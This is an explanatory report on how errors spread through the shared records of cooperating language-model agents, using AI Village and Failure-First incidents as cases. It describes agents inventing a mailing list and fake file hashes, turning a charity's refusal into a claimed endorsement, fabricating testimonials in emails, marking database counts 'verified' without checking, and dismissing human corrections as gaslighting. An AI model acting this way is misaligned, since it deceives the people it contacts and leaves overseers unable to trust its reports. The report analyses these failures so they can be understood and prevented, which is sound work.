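# How mistaken beliefs spread through shared documents among cooperating language-model agents

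## How agents share documents and how an error enters them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by using tools. Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn of the loop, the model reads its input text, chooses an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and receives the result as new text for the next turn.

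Developers increasingly run such agents in teams. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that sixteen agents, working in parallel on the same files, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, describes a lead agent that can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subordinate agents.

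Agents on a team coordinate largely through a *shared record*, which is any text that several of them can read and write, such as a chat, a folder of files or a database of notes. A shared record lets agents build on each other's work without repeating it, but it also means that one agent can use another's mistake as a premise. Most such mistakes are unintentional. When a second agent agrees with a claim in the record, it matters whether that agent has new evidence or is only repeating what it read there.

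### Why agents depend on written notes

A language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million, but an agent that works for days can still fill a window that large. According to Anthropic, recall becomes less accurate as the window fills, long before it is full. This effect is known as context rot.

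The usual remedies for a limited context window replace a long text with a shorter one. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window and starts a fresh one from the summary. In note-taking, the agent writes to a file outside the window and reads it later. A lead agent can also hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent then reads perhaps a tenth as much text as the sub-agent did, often less.

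After any of these steps, the agent relies on what it or a colleague chose to write down. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this in AI Village, a long-running public experiment with 27 agents built on different companies' models. Each agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and begins its next session with that file in its prompt. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) concludes that, for an agent working in a company, information does not exist unless someone has written it down in an accessible place.

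### Forms of shared record

The simplest shared document is a group chat. Messages appear in order with their senders' names, so a reader can see who made a claim first, at least while the message is still in view. In AI Village, the prompt includes only recent chat.

The second widespread form is the shared file, such as a codebase, report or task list. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each agent in an agent team has its own context window, and the team coordinates through a shared task list and direct messages. A file normally shows only its current text, so a guess and a measured value look alike unless the reader opens the version history.

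A message pool adds rules about who reads what. The standard example is *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which imitates a software company with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Each agent publishes structured documents to a common pool and subscribes to the kinds of document its role requires. The architect, for example, mainly follows the product manager's requirements and pays little attention to documents from quality assurance. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived. Hong and colleagues chose fixed document formats over free conversation because messages degrade as they pass from speaker to speaker, as in the game of telephone. Subscription also spares each agent a lot of irrelevant text, but an agent that could have spotted an error may not subscribe to the document that contains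 it.

In a shared memory store, an agent submits a query and receives the matching entries. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, the documentation for an agent that works inside a company's team chat, describes how a decision recorded in a data-engineering channel is available to someone who asks in the analytics channel. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental store in which every agent can retrieve a claim starting in the round after it is admitted. This kind of retrieval separates a claim furthest from its origin, because an agent can receive the entry without the conversation that produced it.

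### One invented figure, step by step

Suppose three agents are preparing a plan for a city's bus company. The first needs the number of electric buses, finds no figure, and writes a fleet note in the shared file saying that the city runs 340. The second, which is planning the depots, uses that figure to calculate that the city needs 170 chargers, one for every two buses. The third, which is drafting the summary, finds 340 in both the fleet note and the depot plan, cites both, and writes that two documents confirm it. The file now contains three entries that agree, but they all rely on a figure that the first agent wrote without a source.

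The second agent's step is *adoption*, in which an agent asserts a claim or relies on it as a premise. If the agent had written only that the fleet note gives 340 without a source, it would have mentioned the claim without adopting it. The third agent's step is *write-back*, in which an agent reads a claim in the shared record and writes it there again, making the claim look better supported than before. An entry's *lineage* is the chain of copies and restatements that links it to its original source. Here both later entries trace back to the fleet note, where the figure was invented. If most of the agents believe the wrong figure and keep believing it, the team has reached a *false consensus*.

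An agent working alone can also spread an error. If the first agent compacts its context window overnight, reads its own note in the morning and builds a budget on 340 buses, the error has spread by *self-propagation*, through the agent's own notes, summaries or earlier output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this pattern in agents generally, where an early error is stored as an assumption and later reappears as apparent corroboration. The spread of an error through a team is therefore not, by itself, evidence against teams, because one agent with the same notes might have done no better.

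### How the error gets in

Invention is only one of at least five ways the bus figure could have gone wrong, and they take different checks to expose.

| How the error enters | In the bus example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The search returns nothing and the agent writes 340 anyway | A request for the source |
| Misreading | A report gives 340 buses of all types; the agent notes 340 electric ones | The cited report |
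| Stale fact | The figure was right two years ago, before the city sold 60 buses | A current source; the old report still matches the note |
| Lost qualification | A report gives "up to 340 by 2030, if funding arrives"; the note keeps 340 | The cited report |
| False outside source | A trade website has the figure wrong and the agent copies it correctly | A second source with a separate origin |

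Fabrication often begins when an agent finds something missing from its memory. Kozobarich observes that agents in the AI Village may then invent a plausible explanation and treat it as fact. They once spent a day searching for a document that had never existed.

An agent can introduce an error by misreading something real. In one game, a secret saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the team's code. An agent built on a DeepSeek model examined irregular spacing in GPT-5's code, assigned the letters E and G to it, and mistook the result for a hidden signature. The spacing had no pattern, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

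An entry can be correct when written and become false later. Anthropic warns users that entries only weeks old can describe a repository, an owner or a convention that no longer exists. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, adds that an old entry can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the entry as expired. A summary from months ago may match the query better than the new evidence does.

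The loss of a qualification is harder to notice, because what remains may be close to the truth. An agent might keep a note that it checked a document thoroughly but drop the doubts it had while checking. According to Kozobarich, only the conclusion is left after enough rounds of summary. Ordinary memory tests can miss these losses. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can score well on overall recall even if it has lost the exact date or identifier that a later action needs.

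An agent can introduce an error into the shared record by accurately copying a false claim from an outside source. Much of the research on such errors concerns attackers who plant falsified documents where an agent's searches will find them. An honest mistake on a website has the same effect on the record.

### Why repetition is not evidence

The trouble with the third bus agent's reasoning shows up in simple arithmetic. Start with even odds that the city has 340 electric buses. Say that an entry favours the claim 3 to 1 if an agent is three times as likely to write it when the claim is true as when it is false. Three agents that investigate separately and each write such an entry multiply the odds three times:

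3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

Now let one agent investigate and two others copy its entry. The copies would contain the figure 340 whether or not it was correct, so each multiplies the odds by 1:

3 × 1 × 1 = 3

Copying a finding leaves the odds that it is correct at 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance. A reader who mistakes the copies for separate findings will estimate the risk of error as one in 28, when it is one in four.

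Real readers often fall between these cases. Suppose each copier catches a false figure one time in five, independently of the other, and never rejects a true one. Each copier then repeats every true figure and 80 per cent of false ones, so each copy multiplies the odds that the figure is right by 1.25. Two such copies raise the odds to about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 82 per cent. They add some evidence, but much less than two fresh investigations would.

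*Independent evidence* is support that does not derive from the same source as the support already recorded. Three agents that each read the same press release have only one source between them, even if none copied another. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) includes shared prompts, shared tools and shared intermediate text among the reasons agents may agree without independent support.

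Qi and colleagues also measured what happens when a system ignores the problem, using a synthetic test with many copied, outdated and otherwise misleading claims. A rule that stored claims according to how often they recurred admitted every valid one, but 59.7 per cent of the claims it admitted should have been rejected. Counting distinct sources did no better, at 62.5 per cent. A rule that estimated how the supporting observations depended on one another, and verified claims before storing them, cut the share to 4 per cent. These percentages depend on how many misleading claims the test's designers chose to include, so the gap between the rules is more informative. The last rule also required much more human review, sending 83 of 120 candidate notes from real agent work to human reviewers.

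Part of the effort comes from the difficulty of tracing which earlier claims an entry is based on. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that identifies the agent and session behind each stored memory, but the log may not show which earlier entry the agent was restating. In the shared-memory benchmark, Li and colleagues logged every retrieval and still had to rely on the agents' own, incomplete declarations to learn which retrieved claim a new one came from. People struggle with this too. When two of Qi and colleagues' reviewers classified how the evidence behind 133 candidate notes was connected, they agreed on 56.4 per cent.

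### Checking the record and checking the world

*Cross-checking* is when one agent tests another's claim, and *self-correction* is when an agent finds and repairs an error in its own output. Either kind of check can use only the shared record or consult sources outside it. The third bus agent used only the shared record when it compared the fleet note with the depot plan. It could have checked an outside source by consulting the vehicle register.

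Checking a claim against the other shared documents can help. If a budget in the same folder covers only 34 buses, the figure of 340 becomes suspicious. But this check can only find contradictions, so it misses an error that every document repeats.

Early versions of MetaGPT ran into this limit, as agents reviewed code by reading it and missed errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent write tests, run the code, and repair it when a test failed, up to three times. This raised the success rate on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, by 5.4 percentage points. The change didn't require a second agent, because the new information came from running the program. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check, so if the requirements document contains a wrong figure, code that follows it can pass every test and still be wrong.

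### Two opposed expectations

More readers should catch more errors. If each reader independently catches one error in five, an error gets past five readers 33 per cent of the time and past ten readers 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic recommends a small version of this, in which one agent does a task and another checks it.

More readers will probably also repeat more errors. Each reader that adopts a claim and writes it back to the document adds to the claim's apparent support, which gives the next reader more reason to accept it. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, a new reader's best choice is to follow the others regardless of its own information. The calculation for ten readers then fails because they no longer judge independently.

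Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, sets out both possibilities and offers a formula for the chance that one agent adopts another's claim:

P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S)

Here c is the confidence of the agent making the claim, D is the disagreement in meaning between the two agents, and S is the source's influence due to its position in the network. The β terms are weights, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The formula has no term for whether the claim is true, so truth can affect adoption only indirectly, for example if agents are less confident when they are wrong or if the reader already holds a different answer.

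Jamshidi tested six agents on 1,317 factual questions. Over five rounds, the agents read one another's answers and replied again. Jamshidi measured the spread of unsupported claims with a reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology in which a value above 1 means that spread sustains itself. The number was 1.08 without any defence, and reached 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. Combining outside verification, adjusted trust between agents and isolation of unreliable ones lowered the overall figure to 0.81, but this result does not show how much outside verification contributed. The undefended teams were close enough to the threshold that a modest change in which agents read each other's answers, or in how often they check outside sources, could determine whether an error dies out.

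## A contact list that never existed: AI Village, 2025

In June 2025, four AI agents spent days looking for a mailing list of 93 people that one of them had made up. They kept searching even after human visitors repeatedly told them the list had never existed. The agents were part of AI Village, the experiment that Kozobarich observed, in which the charity AI Digest gives a group of agents a goal and streams their work live to track what AI systems can do. Nobody planted the error or designed a test around it, so the case shows an honest mistake becoming a false consensus during ordinary work.

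### Four agents with private memories

In June 2025 the village had four agents, far fewer than it has now: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. According to AI Digest's history of the project, Opus had joined only on 23 May, and the agents ran for two hours a day.

Adam Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, described the set-up in *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Each agent had its own Linux computer, which it operated by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. The agents talked in a group chat and used Google accounts to send emails and share documents. To check a fact, an agent had to start a session on its computer, find the right page and read it from screenshots, and the agents struggled with basic steps such as staying logged in. Binksmith suspected that the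 delay in checking made o3 more likely to invent an answer.

Each agent also kept a text memory that no other agent could read. The agent could add a line after each chat message or computer session, and its own model condensed the memory when it grew too long. The agent saw its whole memory whenever it acted. In the 2026 version that Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*, agents saw only recent chat. If the 2025 version did the same, an agent could keep reading its note of a claim long after it could no longer see the original message.

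This design made a false claim easier to spread than to remove. One chat message could lead to entries in four memories, and a correction in the chat changed none of them by itself. Each agent had to accept the correction and then edit its own memory. According to Binksmith, an agent could rewrite something it had since found to be false when it condensed its memory. Until then, the memory could contain both the false claim and the correction.

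### From a request to a four-day search

From 16 May the agents' goal was to write a story, which they called *Resonance*, and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 was responsible for finding a venue, and AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, written by the organisers, lists a budget and a phone among the things o3 made up. Binksmith recalled that the imaginary budget was about $2,000 and that the agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets to decide how to spend it. The other agents tended to accept such claims without question and write them into their memories. After weeks without a venue, the organisers told the team to pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. Sonnet then made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter.

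In the recap's account, o3 then brought up a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. The organisers saw no apparent reason for o3 to invent the list. In the interview, Binksmith mentioned one hypothesis for why o3 habitually claimed to be checking data or running a report when it was doing neither. In the text that models learn from, people who write that they are checking something usually go on to give a more accurate answer, so o3 may have learned to write the phrase without doing the check. Newer models seem less prone to this behaviour. AI Village's review of 2025 reports that GPT-5.2 has not invented resources as o3 did, although later agents in the village did turn a charity's polite refusal into an endorsement.

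o3 had phrased the claim as a request, which made it easier to adopt. An agent that is asked whether a list exists can answer no. An agent that is asked to fetch the list has to assume it exists before it can start. The village's agents rarely refused requests of any kind. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile covering that agent's whole stay, shows that the others agreed to 96 per cent of its 192 requests and carried out 71 per cent. Sonnet agreed to 99 per cent of the 116 requests it received, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. But o3 agreed to every one of the 51 requests it received, so these figures suggest a general readiness to help more than any special trust in o3.

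Sonnet took o3's message as an instruction to create the file. It made an empty one in Google Drive with the expected name, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

All four agents then tried to recover the list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the project's timeline page for this goal, adds that they searched Drive for hours and that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that their copies match. No other agent had a file to compare, and o3's strings made it look as if it had carefully checked a file, which it could not have done. Even a genuine hash would not have shown that the names in the file belonged to real people.

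When the search failed, the agents tried to rebuild the list. Opus went through its mailbox and found the addresses of the other agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets. This was the nearest the team came to testing the claim, because if 93 people had been in touch, some of their addresses should have turned up in a mailbox. But the agents treated the exercise as a way to restore the list. They gave up after four days and accepted that the list had never existed, though the recap does not explain what changed their minds.

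Cheap checks were available at every stage:

| Stage | What the agents did | What would have tested the claim |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mentions the list | Accepted the request | Asking o3 where the 93 names came from |
| Sonnet gets the request | Created an empty file | Searching first and reporting that nothing turned up |
| The file has no contents | Searched for the missing data | Looking up who created the file and when |
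| o3 reports hashes | Kept searching | Asking for the file and recalculating the hash |
| The mailboxes contain no guests | Built substitute lists | Opening the sign-up form and counting the responses |

The file's creation date would have been especially useful. It would have shown that Sonnet made the file after o3 asked for it, so o3 could not have learned of the list from that file.

### Conflicting dates

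AI Digest's accounts differ on how long the search lasted and when it took place. The recap gives its length as four days, while the timeline gives it in hours. *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the AI Village team's later estimate of more than eight hours. The figures are consistent, since four days at two hours a day is eight hours, a sixth of the 48 hours the agents spent on the whole goal. But all three come from the same organisation, so they are not separate measurements, and the eight hours may just be the four days multiplied by two.

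The order of events is harder to reconcile. The recap places the invented list after the choice of Dolores Park. In the timeline, the agents discuss the list on Day 63 (3 June) and choose the park a week later, on Day 70. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. One reason, according to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, is that the model wrote such summaries without seeing inside the agents' computer sessions. The timeline also dates another model's arrival three days earlier than the project history does.

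The search seems more likely to have happened in the week of 10 June. That would put it after the choice of the park, as in the recap, and in the same week as a correction that Binksmith posted on 13 June. But the date for the park also comes from the timeline, and o3 may have mentioned the list some days before the search began. AI Digest shares the full transcripts, including the agents' memory entries and screenshots, with researchers it approves, who could use them to settle the question.

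### Why finding nothing changed so little

By 13 June the agents believed that responses to their sign-up form had been lost. If they thought the mailing list had been lost too, a failed search would not have surprised them or given them a reason to think the list had never existed.

The agents also had good reason to distrust their own searches. Earlier in the project, according to the timeline, they could not find the draft of their story in Drive, which turned out to be scattered across several documents. Gemini had trouble with Gmail's search box, and o3 kept sharing incomplete links that led to error pages. Months later, when the organisers asked the agents to help each other with recurring problems, o3 said it tended to blame "external bugs" such as Drive glitches before questioning its own approach.

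A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent starts out 90 per cent sure that the list exists, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a search finds an existing file 80 per cent of the time, each failure multiplies those odds by 0.2. After three failures they are:

9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.072

That is a probability of about 7 per cent, and a sensible agent would stop. Now suppose the agent thinks a search would find an existing file only 10 per cent of the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds by 0.9, and after ten failures they are:

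9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.1

The agent is still 76 per cent sure. Even this figure assumes that each search is an independent test, and repeating the same query in the same Drive provides less evidence than an independent test would.

Searching for the list also gave the agents more to write about. o3 averaged five computer sessions an hour over its time in the village, so in eight hours it would have had about 40 chances to add a line to its memory. A line such as "searched Drive for the 93-person list, not found" is accurate, but it implies that the list exists, and the agent sees it again in its next prompt. Several such lines can look like a well-documented problem with a real file.

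The empty file probably had a similar effect. Its name suggests that somebody exported 93 addresses, so finding it empty makes it look as if the export failed. But the file existed only because of o3's message, so an agent that treated the two as separate evidence would have counted o3's claim twice. The recap does not describe any agent citing the file as proof, so its influence is inferred from its name and from how long the agents kept looking.

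It is unclear how much of this required a team. o3 could have written the list into its own memory and spent days searching for it alone, by self-propagation. The other three agents added a file with a convincing name and a lot of extra searching, and for four days none of them talked the group out of the belief. Binksmith thought a team like this can be held back by its worst-performing member. AI Digest suspects that the venue search would have gone better with a Claude model in charge, but it did not rerun the event to test this.

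### Corrections from people

The visitors who said there was no list offered independent evidence, because they could watch the agents' work on the live stream and did not have to rely on the agents' memories. But it was hard for the agents to judge how reliable these visitors were, since anyone could post in the chat. Binksmith recalls that some visitors helped while others sent the agents on random quests or trolled them. The chat did not mark the organisers' messages as official, although the agents had learned that Binksmith and his colleague Zak could usually fix things. At one point Opus kept a log in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust.

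On 13 June Binksmith told the agents they were wrong to think their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. He thought that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory", where "hallucinated" means made something up and presented it as fact. His message, as quoted in the timeline, does not mention the 93-person list. The timeline presents the message as a correction of the agents' belief in that list, and a file called an export of 93 could easily be the supposedly lost responses, but the connection is not certain.

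In the passage Carrigan quotes, the AI Village team blames "sycophantic agreement" for spreading the belief. This explains the agents' behavior on the first day better than on the last, when human visitors were telling them to stop. If sycophancy were the only cause, the agents would have had every reason to agree with the visitors. But by then each agent had its own memory of the list, and the visitors were contradicting that memory as well as o3. Kozobarich observes the same pattern in the village more generally, noting that agents usually accept correction from people but may overrule it when it conflicts with the group's recorded history.

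Kozobarich's example is the day-long search for a document that had never existed. When humans told the agents so, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. They pointed to their logs, which accurately showed that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real, but not that it existed. A village history written by an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later praised the agents for choosing "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that reads this history learns to distrust the next correction too, so the error could do harm even after everyone had forgotten the document.

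The details of this incident do not match those of the mailing list, though the two may sound alike. This search took a day, and the agents rejected what the humans told them. The agents looking for the mailing list searched for four days before accepting that it had never existed. Kozobarich does not date the incident or identify the document. Opus 4.5 joined the village months after June 2025, so its history could be a garbled retelling of the earlier episode. Without anything to connect the two, it is safer to treat them as separate and not to assume that the agents looking for the mailing list ever accused anyone of gaslighting.

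### Two checks that worked

On 16 June, the agents thought that nobody had confirmed for the event on 18 June. Then Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight responses. That number comes from the model-written timeline, but the organisers' recap also indicates that people had signed up, since it reports that Opus emailed two people from the sign-up list to ask for help on the day and both said yes. The event went ahead. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo, the volunteer who read the story aloud, puts the audience at 20-odd people, and AI Digest counted 23.

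Opening the form showed the agents whether it had any responses, which neither their memories nor Binksmith's message could establish. He had told them that no responses had been lost, but the form could still have contained some, so an agent that took him to mean it was empty would have made a new mistake.

The second check came after the event, when the agents surveyed attendees. One question was who should lead the village next. Binksmith recounted that o3 announced, without looking at the responses, that it had won. Sonnet, which had earlier created a file because o3 asked for one, opened the survey this time and reported that people had voted for rotating leadership.

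Sonnet and Opus both had an obvious place to look, because a form or survey has a single page of responses that shows zero if nobody has answered. A search of Drive cannot show as clearly that a file doesn't exist, because the file might be in another folder or under another name. The responses also came from people outside the village, so reading them gave the team information that was not already in its chat or memories.

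## Records that said more than their evidence: three incidents

The AI Village agents' notes described a mailing list that had never existed. Three later incidents each began with a real event: a charity answered an email, an agent queried a database, and a lender asked for money back. Each time, agents wrote down more than the event supported, and other agents then relied on those records. The sources vary in strength. AI Village's organisers documented the charity's case from their own logs, a small research project reported its own database error, and an outside observer reconstructed the loan dispute from timestamps.

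### A refusal becomes an endorsement

From 20 to 31 October 2025, the AI Village agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a benefits screener, a web page that shows people which benefits they may qualify for. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the page worked and covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they began emailing charities and had contacted more than 50 by the end of the day.

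Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans*, a November 2025 post on the organisers' blog, that only one charity answered. Heifer International declined both times, in separate replies from different representatives to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 took its reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool", although Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

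The claim grew over dozens of emails:

| Claim about Heifer | Agent | What the wording added |
|---|---|---|
| It declined the tool but "validated" it | Sonnet 4.5, to the team | Approval |
| It found the tool "valuable" | Sonnet 4.5 | Praise |
| It tested how fast the tool loads | Sonnet 4.5 | A test, which o3 had in fact run |
| Its senior director tested the tool | Sonnet 4.5 | A person of rank |
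| It has fully adopted the tool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Use |
| It sees potential for addiction recovery programmes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A new purpose |
| It has validated the tool and is "deploying globally" | Opus 4.1 | Worldwide scale |

Kozobarich quotes an even stronger version, in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90 per cent. Tekofsky dates few of the emails, so the agents may not have sent them in exactly this order.

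The word "validated" made the later steps easier because it can mean either that someone took an idea seriously or that someone tested a product and confirmed that it works. Sonnet 4.5's message to the team still contained the word "declined", but someone reading an email that kept only "validated" could not tell that there had been a refusal. Kozobarich adds that the agents recorded the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach. An agent that follows such a note repeats the claim as part of its instructions, and nothing prompts it to check whether the claim is true.

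Few outsiders could object. The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, across this campaign and another, but they had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

The accounts disagree about how Heifer responded. Tekofsky describes two refusals from two people, while Kozobarich describes one that was probably automated. Neither gives any sign that anyone at Heifer opened the tool. Yet AI Digest's page on the poverty goal states that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the original misreading, also wrote that summary, so the organisers' history of the project still contains the first step of the error.

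### What Opus 4.1 had in its memory

Opus 4.1 wrote to charities that Heifer was deploying the tool, even though Heifer had sent it a refusal, which it had understood correctly. Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof in the agent's memory, with no note that they conflicted. Agents that repeat a colleague's false claim often have nothing to check it against, but Opus 4.1 already had independent evidence in its memory.

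Tekofsky suggests that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A more charitable reading is that, since Heifer had sent two replies, Opus 4.1 may have assumed that its own contact had said no and Sonnet 4.5's contact had been keener. It had no particular reason to think Sonnet 4.5 was wrong. But this would explain only why Opus 4.1 repeated the word "validated". Neither entry in its memory mentioned a deployment, so it must have added that claim itself.

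Alternatively, Opus 4.1 may never have believed the claim and used it because it suited a sales email. Asking the agent outside the campaign whether Heifer used the tool would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If it had answered no, the problem would lie in how it wrote emails, not in how it read its memory. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in any Claude agent's reasoning, but that does not settle what the agents believed.

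### Exaggeration without a shared premise

In the other campaign, the same four Claude agents promoted a daily puzzle game to games journalists and podcast hosts. No colleague had supplied a false endorsement, and the agents made up their own. Most of them were accurate at first and began to invent things after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up exercise, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and engagement figures. Its reasoning beforehand described what the email needed ("User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance") but contained no actual figures.

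The agents therefore exaggerated even without a shared false premise, but sharing one seems to have changed what they claimed. In the puzzle campaign each agent invented different supporters, while in the poverty campaign all four cited Heifer. A charity that heard about Heifer from two of the agents might have taken the second email as confirmation of the first.

The comparison is rough because the agents may have carried the habit of exaggerating from one campaign to the next in their memories, and because Tekofsky gives striking examples without counting how many emails contained each claim. The other agents add little evidence. GPT-5 sent only seven emails and also misrepresented Heifer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, but according to AI Digest it was locked out of its email for most of the charity campaign, so it may have had few chances to repeat the claim.

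### A fresh date on an old figure

Failure-First, a research project on the safety of embodied AI (systems that act through a physical body, such as a robot), found a similar problem in its own records. Its agents shared two files. One contained their coordination notes, and the other was supposed to be the single authoritative list of the project's statistics. A person who checked that list against the project's database found large differences:

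| | Metrics file | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Results with a grade from a language model | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Results without a grade | 220 | 6,342 |
| Models | 146 | 144 |

The file listed almost 99 per cent of the project's results as graded, but only 63 per cent had been, which left more than 6,000 ungraded.

The error began with an agent that queried the database and entered a count. Later agents updated the files and added phrases such as "verified against DB" without running a new query. In at least one session, the agent "verified" the count by checking that the metrics file and the coordination notes gave the same number. The number in the notes had been copied from the metrics file, so the comparison could reveal a copying mistake but not a wrong count.

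The agents also updated the "Last verified" date each time. This write-back did more harm than simply repeating the number. An old date would have warned readers that the figure might be out of date, but a recent one gave them a sensible reason to think somebody had just checked the database. Measuring how much the word "verified" adds to an agent's trust takes a controlled experiment.

Failure-First blames the pressure to work efficiently. Its instructions to agents included the line "If a deterministic path exists, do not explore", and running a query for a number already in the file would have looked like wasted effort. Adding up the counts would not have exposed the error either, because the agents had the split badly wrong but the total nearly right. The two counts in the metrics file add up to 17,531 results and the two in the database to 17,286, a difference of 1.4 per cent.

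The first agent may have arrived at the figure by counting every result when it meant to count only the graded ones. The supposed number of graded results, 17,311, is only 25 more than the true number of all results. Failure-First does not propose this explanation, and the database may have changed between the two counts. The project calls the figure a fabrication, but its timeline starts with a real query, whose session it could not identify. A misread query result would fit that timeline at least as well as an invented number.

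The report is sound evidence of the size of the error but weaker evidence of its history. Anyone with access to the project can check the size by comparing a file with a database, and Failure-First had little reason to invent such an embarrassing result. Its account of the history relies on old versions of the two files. The report documents the circular check "in at least one case", so it is unclear how many of the renewed dates depended on such a check. Failure-First's *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a draft policy brief about the same incident, describes the findings as only "directionally indicative" because they come from a single case.

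Failure-First presents the problem as a property of multi-agent systems, arguing that a user can audit a single agent's work within one session. That contrast holds only if the single agent stops after one session. An agent that returned to its own metrics file every morning could renew the date in the same way and mislead itself. Working in a team made the error harder to trace, since each agent could assume that another had done the check.

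The project proposed two changes. Agents would have to write whether they got a number by querying the database or by reading the metrics file, and they would have to run a script comparing the file with the database before renewing the date. The first change would keep a record of where each figure came from, and the second would bring in evidence from outside the shared files. But if the script counted the wrong thing, it would confirm the wrong number every time.

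### A debt becomes a pressure campaign

In July 2026, AI Village gave each agent its own goal. Claude Opus 4.6 had to earn as much as possible on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). Claude Opus 4.5 had to attract subscribers to its Substack newsletter. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to improve the wellbeing of AI systems, as AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* records.

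Opus 4.6 started with Ṁ500 and borrowed another Ṁ5,000 through an arrangement that Opus 4.5 relayed. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model promised on 5 August that it "absolutely" intended to repay, then flatly refused two days later. floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* uses the project's public recordings to work out what happened between those dates.

Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Sinner. On the morning of 6 August, the day before the loan was due, it discovered that he had not won two of the Grand Slam titles it had credited to him. It could not easily turn its bets into cash, and it considered selling them at a loss to meet the deadline.

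Just before 2 p.m., somebody broke into its Manifold account. Opus 4.6 had left an access token, which works like a password, in a file that anyone could read. The intruder took Ṁ1,765 and later returned it. AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, a page about the agents' work from July to November, reports that restoring the account took 11 minutes. Observers later decided that this was "white hat" hacking, which is meant to expose a weakness, not exploit it, but the agents could not have known that during the attack.

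About half an hour after the break-in, a Manifold user asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 declined to move its money based on a relayed message and asked the user to email it directly. This was a sensible precaution after a theft, but it addressed only how the request had arrived, not the debt itself.

GLM-5.2 was watching Opus 4.6's public messages out of concern for its welfare. The agents classified attempts to manipulate them as Pattern 14. At 3:16 p.m. GLM-5.2 recorded a repeat of the repayment request as instance 58 of that pattern. Eight minutes later it concluded that Opus 4.6 faced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the other agents to be careful about relaying further demands. The three parties were the user who had made the request, the lender (who had used the word "scam"), and another commenter.

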